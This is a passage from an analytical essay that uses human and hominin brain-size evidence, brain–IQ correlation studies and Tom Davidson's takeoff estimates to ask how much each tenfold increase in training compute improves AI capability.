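| *Homo naledi* | 465 to 610 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 335,000 to 236,000 years ago |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 430 | 1.2 | 100,000 to 60,000 years ago |
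| Neanderthal | 1,450 | 3.9 | about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1,350 | 3.7 | from about 300,000 years ago |

*Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and had a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Archaeologists found stone tools in the same cave, along with cut-marked bones of young elephant-like animals. Some researchers think the species descended from *Homo erectus* and became smaller on Flores. If so, its lineage lost about half its brain volume and still made tools, which suggests that brain organisation mattered more than size. Others think it descended from an earlier ancestor whose brain was always small.

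However, stone tools are weak evidence of humanlike intelligence, since other human relatives with small brains were making them more than two million years ago. Simple flakes show that *Homo floresiensis* was probably ahead of any living ape, but we can't infer anything from them about language or long-term planning.

The claims for *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, are bolder. Lee Berger's team, which excavated the fossils, argues that the species carried its dead deep into a cave, buried them and engraved the walls. If the team is right, a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's was enough for behaviour that most archaeologists associate with brains more than twice as large. Critics reply that natural processes could have moved and covered the bones, and that nobody has shown that *Homo naledi* made the engravings. Until this is settled, the species is poor evidence either way.

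Neanderthals had brains as large as ours or larger, yet modern humans replaced them. They were heavily built and lived in small groups that would have lost skills easily, so they may have been as intelligent as we are. But above about 1,300 cubic centimetres, brain volume does not seem to explain which human species prospered.

A human brain is 0.56 orders of magnitude heavier than a chimpanzee's, but the increase came together with new wiring, a longer childhood and the beginnings of cumulative culture. If we credit the whole ape-to-human step to size, we get an upper limit on the gain per tenfold increase in brain size, and the true gain from size alone could be much lower.

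### Why did brains stop growing?

Brain volume has not risen noticeably in our species for at least the past 100,000 years. If a larger brain is so useful, some disadvantage must have outweighed the benefit of further growth. Shulman told Patel that one reason is energy. Doubling the brain would raise its share of the body's energy use from about 20 per cent to about 40, and children's brains need an even larger share. For most of history many people died of infection or famine, so someone who needed less food, or who could put more of it into the immune system, often had a better chance of surviving than someone who was slightly cleverer.

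Every generation also brings new harmful mutations, and selection removes them faster when they do more damage to survival. If malaria killed more people than poor planning did, selection would have removed mutations that weakened resistance to malaria faster than those that slightly reduced intelligence. Selection for other useful traits, such as digesting starch and milk after the spread of farming, could also have spread harmful mutations along with the useful ones.

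Childbirth limits the size of a newborn's head. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would bring superintelligence. But some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive, so he doubts that our species is at the limit. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolution.

Slow development is also a disadvantage. Econlib (2005) describes an argument by the economist Arthur Robson, who compared the food that hunter-gatherer parents give their children with what those children later produce. At a chimpanzee's death rate, too few children would live long enough to make up for the food they were given. A longer childhood could therefore evolve only as mortality fell, and a larger brain with still more to learn would presumably require even lower mortality.

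Shulman makes the same point with the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. He says that by this standard a human-sized brain should study for millions of years. If we treat each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections as a parameter, it would need two quadrillion tokens, which would take more than six million years at ten tokens a second. Brains do not learn as language models do, so the figure is only an illustration. But it suggests that learning time limited our ancestors well before the number of neurons did, and an even larger brain would have had the same few decades to learn.

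Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. Doubling its volume while keeping its shape increases every distance by 26 per cent. At 10 metres a second, a plausible speed for a thin insulated nerve fibre, a signal needs 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, which is longer than the roughly 10 milliseconds a neuron needs between signals. Thicker fibres are faster, but they take up space and push everything further apart. Larger brains can work around these delays by doing more processing locally, but this leaves weaker links between distant regions.

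Most of these are burdens that grow with brain size, and they are weak evidence about whether a larger brain would think better. Only the shortage of learning time and the delay in signals reduce the mental benefit of each additional gram. Yudkowsky distinguishes the effect of brain size on intelligence from the effect of intelligence on the number of surviving children, and either could be weak. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, was widely thought the cleverest person of his time but had only one child.

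The distinction matters because an AI developer faces different costs. In the model above, the best size is *v*/*c*, so a brain with logarithmic returns stops growing when another gram would do more harm than good, even if further growth would add much more intelligence. Machines don't have to fit through a birth canal or survive famines. Doubling a machine's training time roughly doubles the bill, whereas with each extra year of childhood, more of our ancestors' children died before adulthood. Signal delays are also much shorter in machines, since an optical fibre carries a signal 100 metres in half a microsecond, although moving data between chips still slows large training runs. *v* is also high for a company that earns money from intelligence, so it can keep paying for growth long after natural selection would have stopped, even if each doubling adds no more intelligence than the last.

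## What do differences in brain size among people show?

Brain size changed along with wiring, childhood and culture on the way from apes to humans, so its effect is hard to isolate. Comparing living people gives a better chance of isolating it, because they differ in brain size but share almost everything else that separates us from apes. However, human brains don't vary much in size. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* describes a scanning study of 46 adults whose brain volumes ran from 975 to 1,499 cubic centimetres, a 1.5-fold range.

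### A weak but real correlation

An IQ score shows where a person ranks among other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It is 0 if there is no such relationship and 1 if one quantity perfectly predicts the other. If *r* is the correlation between brain volume and IQ, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average have IQs that are, on average, *r* standard deviations above 100. If *r* is 0.24, that is 3.6 points. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in IQ associated with brain volume, which here is 6 per cent. If we picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58 times in 100.

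Estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence have fallen as samples have grown. The first study to use brain scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 students. A 2005 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found 0.33. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) pooled 148 samples with more than 8,000 people and found 0.24.

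Part of the fall comes from publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish strong results and leave weak ones unpublished. Pietschnig and his colleagues asked other researchers for results they had never reported. The average correlation was 0.30 in the published samples and 0.17 in the unpublished ones. They concluded that the literature had overestimated the link, but that it remained after every correction they tried.

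Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues updated their analysis in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), which covers 194 samples and more than 26,000 people. Different reasonable choices about which samples to include and how to combine them give different answers, so they ran the analysis in 432 ways, for example with and without patients, children or weaker IQ tests. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. Their summary figure is again 0.24, which they think selective reporting still inflates somewhat.

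Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argue that 0.24 is too low. They object that the 2015 average mixed healthy people with patients and made no allowance for samples in which everyone had similar IQs, which weakens any correlation. Short or narrow IQ tests weaken it too. With healthy adults and the best tests, their estimate rises to 0.39. The 2022 data support their point about tests, since healthy samples gave 0.31 with the best tests and 0.19 with the next best. But the studies with the best tests are also smaller, with about 3,300 people in total compared with 18,000.

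A large study avoids much of this argument if it will be published whatever it finds. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, registered their analysis plan in advance and used scans of 13,608 British adults from the UK Biobank, a health research project. After allowing for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and IQ score. Their IQ test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and people who took it twice often got quite different scores. Correcting for that noise raises the correlation to as much as 0.25. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, combined four tests and estimated a correlation of 0.28 from up to 18,426 people in the same project.

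### Comparing brothers and sisters

A correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 does not show that larger brains make people cleverer. Well-fed children from prosperous homes may grow larger brains and also go to better schools. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Bigger Brains Linked With Slightly Better Cognitive Performance*, Nave suggests that people with larger brains may be better parents. Their children would then inherit large brains and also do well on tests, even if the children's own brain size had no effect on their scores.

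Comparing siblings removes most of these explanations, because siblings have the same parents and usually grow up in the same home. It also addresses the effect of who marries whom. Lee and Morris (2025) explain that if clever people tended to marry people with large heads, the genes for both traits would end up in the same families, and the traits would go together even if neither affected the other. But chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives, so a child who gets the copy for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling to get an unrelated copy for a higher IQ. If the sibling with the larger brain still tends to score higher, this marriage pattern cannot be the reason.

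Early sibling studies found no link between brain size and intelligence within families, but they had fewer than 100 people each. With 35 pairs, the margin of error on a correlation is about a third either way, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be easy to miss. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found a within-family correlation of 0.18 in 1,022 people, and 0.19 in a further 2,698 using head circumference, a rougher guide to brain size. These figures are a little lower than the correlations in the general population, which suggests that family background accounts for some of the link but not most of it.

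Siblings can still differ in illness or schooling, and mental activity might itself enlarge the brain. Genetic studies help address these problems. If larger brains raise intelligence, a gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ, whereas a variant that raises IQ may do so without changing brain size. Lee and Morris describe a test of both predictions. All 24 of the sites in the genome most strongly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction as brain volume. Of the 243 sites most strongly linked to IQ, only 62 per cent shifted brain volume in the same direction as IQ, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

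We'd expect this pattern if brain size were one of many causes of intelligence, although the pattern has weakened as larger studies have found more genetic sites. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, so most of the genetic influence on IQ is unrelated to brain size. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

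### Why should more neurons help?

It isn't obvious why extra neurons would help with an IQ test. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Scott Alexander considers a typical test item, a visual pattern to be completed within a minute. He doubts that extra neurons help by storing more facts or past patterns. Someone who has practised on thousands of such puzzles has stored far more patterns than a gifted beginner, but the beginner still does better.

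His preferred explanation is that a brain has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. AI researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference because activity meant for one concept partly triggers others. To solve a puzzle, a person must try many possibilities before the pattern of activity fades into noise. A brain with more neurons needs less overlap, so the search may be more accurate and the pattern may last longer.

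In the simplest mathematical version, each concept is a random pattern across *n* neurons, and the typical interference between two concepts shrinks as 1/√*n*. Ten per cent more neurons would reduce interference by about 5 per cent, and ten times as many would reduce it by about 68 per cent. Real brains surely organise their concepts better than at random.

A friend of Alexander's suggests a related idea, that more neurons allow more patterns of activity, much as a language with more words can express more. Spare capacity also creates many nearly right ways to represent an answer, so a learner finds one sooner. The friend adds that this may help only up to a point, since English and Chinese both have enough words for almost anything. All of this is speculation. Alexander doesn't know of any study of whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, and counting them would require dissolving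 the brain.

### From a correlation to a gain per tenfold

Tom Davidson (2023), in a report on how quickly AI might overtake people, takes a 10 per cent larger brain to be worth about 5 IQ points, a figure that he sets beside the gains AI systems get from more compute. A 10 per cent increase is 0.041 of an order of magnitude, so the gain per tenfold is

$$\frac{5}{\log_{10}(1.1)} = \frac{5}{0.0414} \approx 120 \text{ IQ points}.$$

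We can run the same calculation from any correlation if we know how much brains vary. Nave and colleagues' results imply that the standard deviation of brain tissue volume is about 106 cubic centimetres, or 9 per cent of an average brain of about 1,200. A brain 9 per cent larger therefore goes with 15 × *r* more IQ points, and

$$\text{gain per tenfold} = \frac{15\,r}{\log_{10}(1.09)} \approx 400\,r.$$

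| Estimate | Correlation | IQ points for a 10% larger brain | IQ points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022, lowest | 0.10 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Lee and colleagues, within families | 0.18 | 3.0 | 72 |
| Nave and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.19 | 3.1 | 76 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022, main | 0.24 | 4.0 | 96 |
| Published samples in the 2015 meta-analysis | 0.30 | 5.0 | 120 |
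| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022, highest | 0.37 | 6.1 | 148 |

Davidson's figure of 120 points matches a correlation of about 0.30, the correlation in published studies before adjusting for unpublished ones. Most of the better evidence points to between 70 and 110 points. The 9 per cent spread in brain size covers men and women together, and brains vary less within one sex. Using the narrower spread would raise some of these figures by up to a quarter, so 120 is on the high side but still plausible.

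The bigger problem is extrapolating to a tenfold increase in brain size. That is about 24 successive increases of 10 per cent, so an error of one IQ point in the effect of a 10 per cent increase becomes an error of about 24 points for a tenfold increase. The data cover a much narrower range, since a 1.5-fold difference in volume is less than a fifth of an order of magnitude.

People's brain sizes vary too little for us to tell whether the relationship is logarithmic. Suppose it is a straight line, with each extra 10 per cent of an average brain adding 5 points. A brain 20 per cent larger than average would then add 10 points, compared with 9.6 on a logarithmic curve, and no study could detect the difference. At ten times the average size, the straight line would add 450 points and the logarithmic curve 120. The relationship might equally flatten out. Nave and colleagues found that it was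 weaker, or perhaps absent, among people with unusually small or large brains, though their sample included few such people.

The figure wrongly predicts a difference in average IQ between men and women. In the study of 46 adults, the men's brains averaged 1,274 cubic centimetres and the women's 1,131, a difference of about 13 per cent. At 120 points per tenfold, men should score about 6 points higher, yet the average IQs of men and women are the same. *Does Brain Size Matter?* reports that men have about 23 billion neurons in the neocortex and women about 19 billion, so a prediction based on neuron counts would be even further off. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features, such as women's thicker cortex, make up for the smaller volume. If such features can cancel a 13 per cent difference in size, a rule based on size alone can't be relied on to hold over a tenfold difference.

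An IQ of 220 would also not correspond to any rank among people, because far too few people have ever lived for anyone to be that rare.

### Why do people differ so much?

If brains and language models follow similar scaling laws, the small range of brain sizes is hard to reconcile with the wide range of human ability. Under those laws, a model 1.5 times larger is only slightly better. By the Chinchilla formula, making a 70-billion-parameter model 1.5 times larger without giving it more text lowers its loss by about 0.01, a fifth of the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. People with the smallest and largest healthy brains should therefore be nearly equal in ability, with everyone else in between. Yet some people produce new mathematics while others struggle with fractions. Even if a tenfold increase in brain size added 120 IQ points, the 90 points between an IQ of 55 and one of 145 would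 require a 5.6-fold difference in brain size.

There are at least four possible explanations for this. Perhaps so many problems are close to the human level of difficulty that a tiny improvement in ability makes many more of them solvable. Perhaps the differences between people really are tiny, and look large only to us. Harmful mutations might impair thinking without affecting brain size, or brains of the same size might be wired better or worse.

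If solvable problems are densely packed, small changes in loss should bring large changes in what a model can do. Chinchilla's clear lead over Gopher on MMLU, despite an almost equal loss, supports this. If the idea is right, scaling laws understate how much further compute would improve what models can do. The idea explains how a small difference in loss could look large, but not why people with brains of the same size would differ in loss at all. Brain size has a correlation of 0.24 with IQ, which leaves about 94 per cent of the variation in IQ unexplained.

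The idea that we exaggerate the differences between people is partly true, because of how psychologists build tests. A question that everyone or no one gets right can't distinguish between people, so IQ tests leave out the many things that nearly all people can do, such as recognising a face or following a conversation. A small advantage can also have large consequences when people compete, since only the first person to prove a theorem gets the credit. However, chess programs took about thirty years to get from club level to champion, which is evidence against the view that all human differences are trivial, although training accounts for some of the range between club players and champions.

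Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, and some could make neurons noisier or less efficient. Noise would do the most damage to long chains of reasoning, where errors build up, and much less to tasks like recognising an object, which the brain does in one quick pass. If this is right, differences in intelligence between people come mostly from how far each of us falls short of what a human-sized brain could do. A machine with the computing power of a brain and no such defects might be well ahead of any living person. Removing mutations would bring smaller and smaller gains as a brain approached its limit, unless the brain also grew.

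Genetic studies since 2018 fit part of this account. They have found very many sites that influence IQ, each with a tiny effect. Lee and Morris report that the strongest tend to affect how neurons develop and how synapses, the connections between neurons, work. Many small independent effects would add up to the smooth bell curve that IQ scores follow. But these results don't show that the variants are harmful mutations rather than ordinary variation, or how clever someone without harmful mutations would be. The studies cover mainly common variants, and the most damaging mutations are usually rare.

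Differences in wiring could produce large gaps in ability between brains of equal size, just as better algorithms do for models of equal compute. IQ scores don't cluster, so people probably don't fall into a few distinct types of brain, but their wiring can still vary by degrees. Genes might slightly change how quickly synapses adjust, or how many connections a region keeps, much as AI developers tune a model's learning rate. According to *Does Brain Size Matter?*, patterns of connection between brain regions explained about 25 per cent of the variation in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), about four times as much as brain volume does. This early result may shrink in larger samples, as the correlation with volume did. It is also hard to interpret, because a lifetime of hard thinking could shape the connections.

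The genetic evidence favours mutations and wiring over the other two explanations, but it can't distinguish between them, because a mutation that alters synapses also changes the wiring. Either way, most differences between people are closer to differences in software than in compute. In the logarithmic formula, they could change the starting point *a*, the gain per tenfold *b*, or both. An AI developer can measure *a* and *b* by training the same design at several sizes, but nobody can test one person's brain at several sizes.

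## Would ten times more compute buy a step as large as ape to human?

To compare brains with language models, we have to express a difference in brain size as a difference in training compute. This is easier because neither brains nor neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, need much redesign as they grow. *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (2020) points out that the cortex has about 13 million neurons in a mouse and 16 billion in a person, with hardly any change in layout. Developers likewise train today's largest networks with essentially the same method they use for tiny ones.

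The comparison needs only ratios, so we don't have to know how many FLOP a synapse is worth. If a human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's, the same unknown number applies to both. Absolute comparisons depend on that number, and they have a poor record. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) matched the brain's two main language areas to a model with 400 to 700 billion parameters. If that match is read as one-for-one, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, would already have been about as good with language as a person. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who matched computers to the brain's operations per second, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

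### Two ways to turn a brain into compute

One way to compare brain size with compute is to treat synapses as the counterpart of parameters. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson cites evidence that the number of synapses in primates increases roughly in proportion to brain volume. A brain three times larger would therefore correspond to a model with three times as many parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, so training that model takes nine times the compute.

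The other way is to compare how much computing each brain does while it learns. A brain three times larger does about three times as much computing per second. If people and chimpanzees learn for equally long, as Davidson assumes, the human total is about three times the chimpanzee's. If a human childhood is twice as long, it is about six times.

The two methods disagree because a larger brain does not automatically get more experience. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) applies the square law to a person with a doubled brain and concludes that a 15-year childhood would have to last 60 years. That seems to count the extra size twice, because the doubled brain would also do twice as much computing each year. Thirty years should be enough, though that is still far longer than any real childhood.

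Davidson also supposes that evolution improved the brain's "software" enough to make each unit of computing about three times as effective. This raises the human advantage over apes to roughly tenfold, which corresponds to ten times the training compute if we compare training with lifetime learning, or a hundred times if we compare model size with brain size.

| Assumption | Ape-to-human step, as a factor in training compute | Orders of magnitude | Ape-to-human steps in one 70-fold GPT generation |
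|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning, equal childhoods | 3 | 0.48 | 3.9 |
| Lifetime learning, human childhood twice as long | 6 | 0.78 | 2.4 |
| Model size | 9 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Lifetime learning, better software | 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Model size, better software | 100 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The last column is our own calculation. On most of these assumptions, the ape-to-human step takes about one order of magnitude or less, and a GPT generation should equal nearly two such steps or more. The 0.9 figure is too low because it includes better software for brains but not for models. Davidson puts GPT-3 about 300 times above GPT-2 in effective compute, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. That would make the generation equal to 1.2 steps even on the least generous assumption.

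### If the GPT steps look smaller than that

GPT-3 and GPT-4 were large improvements, but few people would say that either was a bigger advance than the one from chimpanzee to human.

Davidson warns that people probably notice differences less between systems much less capable than themselves. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both fell far short of an educated adult, so the gap between them could have been larger than it looked. This concern gets weaker as models improve, because we can now compare them with people on the same exams.

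Brain size may explain only part of the ape-to-human step, and wiring and culture the rest. If size explains half of it, a GPT generation is worth about one step, and if size explains a quarter, it is worth half a step. *From generative AI to the brain* gives a rule for board games in which a player's expected share of wins equals its share of the two players' combined size, so a player three times larger wins 75 per cent of the time. Human brains are about three times larger than chimpanzee brains, so by this rule a chimpanzee would win a quarter of its reasoning contests against a person. That is far more than anyone expects, which suggests that size is only part of the difference.

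Or language models may gain less from each tenfold increase than brains do. Redwood Research leans towards this view for today's systems but expects the returns to move closer to the brain's as AI improves, at least once systems are well beyond human level. In that case, future tenfold increases would be worth more than past ones, and extrapolating from the GPT series would underestimate them.

### Davidson's gap

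Davidson's 2023 forecast used both kinds of evidence to estimate how much effective compute must increase to go from training an AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to training one that can do all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counted AI as able to do a task only if firms could profitably adapt their work to let AI do it, and could finish adapting within a year.

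AI results suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Davidson guessed that two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would cross it. Extrapolations of GPT scores also implied that models would master some benchmarks four or five orders of magnitude before others, and he expected real jobs to vary more than benchmarks do.

The estimate for Go is smaller. Davidson put the distance from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world at 2,800 Elo points, and estimated from the training of AlphaGo Zero that each doubling of compute added 300 to 700 points. At that rate, covering the distance takes one to three orders of magnitude of compute. But Jones measured a rate several times lower in Hex, 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, at which 2,800 points would take 5.6 orders of magnitude. Redwood Research cautions that progress within a single training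 run, such as AlphaGo Zero's, can look misleadingly fast.

Davidson used brain size to estimate a gap of about two orders of magnitude in training compute between doing under 20 per cent of tasks and doing nearly all of them. By his figures, a tenfold larger brain adds 110 to 120 IQ points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155, which he thought would cover that gap. A tenfold larger brain corresponds to two orders of magnitude of training compute if brain size is matched to model size, and one if it is matched to lifetime learning. If the relevant IQ range is only 70 to 125, the gap shrinks to half an order of magnitude. In his summary, published by Open Philanthropy, where he worked, Davidson describes himself as "extrapolating heroically" from brains.

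He also made the comparison with rats, whose brains have about a hundredth as many synapses as ours. He thought a rat bred for the purpose might be able to do a fifth of human tasks, which would make the gap four to six orders of magnitude. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) concludes that human ability follows absolute brain size only because people are large-bodied primates, which is a reason to leave rats out.

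Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The two bodies of evidence disagree partly because they measure different things. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI can therefore take over some tasks very early and others very late, which widens the gap between partial and full automation even if general ability rises steeply with compute. So the difference between five and two doesn't by itself show that models gain less than brains do from each tenfold increase.

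Davidson guessed that investors would wake up to AI around 2034. Within months of the report's release, Scott Alexander called this far too conservative in Astral Codex Ten, and he was no longer sure that AI couldn't already do 20 per cent of jobs. He also observed that two orders of magnitude more compute had brought a smaller improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than AI would need to go from doing 20 per cent of jobs to doing all of them, which counts against the low estimates based on brain size.

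The largest training run Davidson knew of in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 170 times as much three years later. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute grew by 3.7 orders of magnitude over that period, almost as much as his best-guess gap. But he placed the start of the gap, the 20 per cent mark, at 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. On the same assumptions, Grok 4 reached only about 10²⁹, so by his estimate AI had not yet entered the gap. There is no agreed measure of the share of tasks AI can do, and the size of the gap remains untested.

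GPT-4.5 is a more direct test of the brain-based rate. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes it as perhaps the only model with a solid tenfold increase in effective compute, and asks whether pre-training had stopped producing gains or GPT-4.5 had only lacked good reinforcement learning. If a tenfold increase produced an ape-to-human step, GPT-4.5 should have been as far ahead of GPT-4 as humans are of apes, but it led by only 11 ECI points.

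### Exchange rates in IQ points

Redwood Research found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations of human scores on the SAT (the US college entrance test), 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on an advanced high school calculus exam. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, so the gain was around one standard deviation per tenfold increase, and Redwood Research settled on 1.2. That would be 18 IQ points if one standard deviation on an exam were worth 15. But law school applicants are more able than the general public and vary less in ability, so 18 is probably too high.

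The same essay estimates from brain size that ten times more training compute would add six standard deviations of IQ if compute is proportional to brain size, and three if compute grows as the square of brain size. It gives these figures less weight than the AI results. Youth and a lack of harmful mutations may both enlarge a brain and make it work better for other reasons, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of size.

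A 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong derived an exchange rate from the way success rates rise. The chance of answering a given question correctly tends to follow an S-shaped curve,

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-d)}},$$

where *x* is ability, *d* is the difficulty of the question and *k* sets how steeply the curve climbs. The chance goes from 10 to 90 per cent as ability rises by about 4.4/*k*. On IQ tests built from such curves, that climb takes about 50 IQ points for a typical question, and between 25 and 70 or more across questions. AI systems usually climb from 10 to 90 per cent on a benchmark over about one order of magnitude of effective training compute, and the range is from a half to two. If the two climbs cover the same distance, ten times more effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points. The essay's author allows for an error of a factor of two, which gives a range from 25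 to 100.

The weak point is the assumption that the two climbs match. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its climb should be wider than that of any single question, and the true rate could be above 50 points per tenfold increase in compute. Direct testing suggests a lower rate. TrackingAI, a project that gives models IQ-style questions, recorded a rise from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. The essay treats this as a lower bound, because an AI finds some items much easier than a person would and others much harder, so its score on the whole test rises more slowly.

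One commenter objected that the curves have this shape because benchmark makers set the difficulty so that models neither fail everything nor pass everything, and developers stop reporting benchmarks that models have mastered. The curves would then look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

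Another commenter compared models with their smaller versions, such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which has less than half as many parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, halving a model's size quarters its training compute. At 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute, that should lower IQ by 30 points, and the commenter did not think the gaps were that large. The author replied that TrackingAI gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 130 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 113, and that small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, which makes them more capable than their size would suggest.

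The exchange rate would also put IQs of 55 and 145 almost two orders of magnitude apart in effective training compute, although healthy brains differ in size by a factor of only about 1.5. The essay suggests that people may vary a great deal in how much of the brain they use for abstract thought.

### Gains per tenfold, side by side

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* measures the gain from more compute by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

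| Evidence | Resource multiplied by ten | Gain | Rough equivalent in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (Redwood Research) | Effective training compute | 1.2 standard deviations | 18 |
| TrackingAI, 2024 to 2026 | Effective training compute | 15 to 20 IQ points | 15 to 20 |
| LessWrong essay | Effective training compute | 50 IQ points | 25 to 100 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Redwood Research) | Training compute | 2 to 4 standard deviations | 30 to 60 |
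| Brain size among people, matched to model size | Training compute | 35 to 55 IQ points | 35 to 55 |
| Brain size among people, matched to lifetime learning | Training compute | 70 to 110 IQ points | 70 to 110 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Effective training compute | 10 to 15 index points | none |
| *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* | Training compute | Tasks 5 times longer | none |
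| Chess programs since 1957 | Computing power | 242 Elo points | none |
| Hex programs | Training compute | 500 Elo points | none |
| Memory test across primates | Brain weight | 26 percentage points | none |
| Ape to human, matched to model size | Training compute | About one ape-to-human step | none |

The rows for human brain size use the 70 to 110 points per tenfold increase in size that the better studies imply, halved where the square law applies. The results are two to six times the figure from exams.

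### Why the comparison may fail

Training a model starts from random numbers, but a newborn's brain starts with wiring that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. None of the conversions above counts that earlier work. The ape-to-human step is also a single event. Alexander describes Davidson's attempt to state the strongest case for treating it as a warning, in which evolution selects only for speed, produces cheetahs and falcons, and then accidentally produces people, who invent cars and rockets. Davidson agreed that he would be two or three times as likely to see this in a world where a new technique could suddenly improve AI by orders of magnitude as in a world where none could. But he changed his forecast little, because the example is imaginary and would be only one case even if it were real.

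Brains also learn from far less data. Chinchilla was trained on thousands of times more text than anyone hears or reads by adulthood. A child with a larger brain hears no more words than other children, so a closer analogy would be a model that triples in size while its training text stays the same. By the Chinchilla formula, tripling a 70-billion-parameter model in this way would lower its loss only as much as doubling its compute, roughly, and dividing that compute optimally between model size and training text. A 70-fold GPT generation would then equal almost six ape-to-human steps, which makes the puzzle worse.

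The size of the whole brain may be the wrong quantity to compare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that much of the brain runs the body and processes the senses, so the part needed for thought might be a tenth of the total or less. If that part grew more than threefold between apes and people, the ape-to-human step took more compute than the table shows. The paper also notes that people born with only one hemisphere, and so half the usual cortex, can function normally. At 70 to 110 IQ points per tenfold, halving the brain should lower IQ by 21 to 33 points. A person can score that much lower and still live an ordinary life, so these cases are only weak evidence that size matters less than the correlations imply.

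Language models also have a different mix of abilities from people. Chimpanzees and people differ in language, planning and social learning together, while a language model may write working programs and still fail at something a child finds easy. A single number for a model's gain, whether in IQ points or index points, averages over a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no person has.

Chimpanzees accumulate little culture, so culture widens the gap between them and humans. Language models of every size start with the written record, so families of open models come closer to showing the effect of size alone. In most of these families, tripling the number of parameters added five to seven ECI points, about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If brains behaved similarly, most of the difference between an ape and an engineer came from wiring and culture.

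## Is the logarithm a fact about intelligence or about the way it is scored?

Chess ratings and ECI scores both rise by roughly equal amounts with each tenfold increase in compute. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the historical gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute means that a program's strength grows as compute to the power 0.6. Whether a chess program's returns to compute are logarithmic or follow a power law therefore depends on the measure.

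### Stretching a scale

Suppose three systems trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute score 1, 2 and 3. Squaring the scores, or raising ten to the power of each, leaves the systems in the same order.

| Compute | Score | Score squared | Ten to the power of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 9 | 1,000 |

Returns to compute are logarithmic in the second column and exactly proportional in the last. Any logarithmic score can be rescaled to be proportional to compute *C*, because if *s* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*), then 10 to the power *s*/*b* is a constant times *C*.

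Choosing a different zero or unit for the scale leaves the curve logarithmic. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses a capability scale with an arbitrary origin and unit, and neither affects the index. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others changes the shape of the curve. So we learn little about intelligence from finding that returns are logarithmic, unless we have a reason to think that the step from 1 to 2 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 2 to 3.

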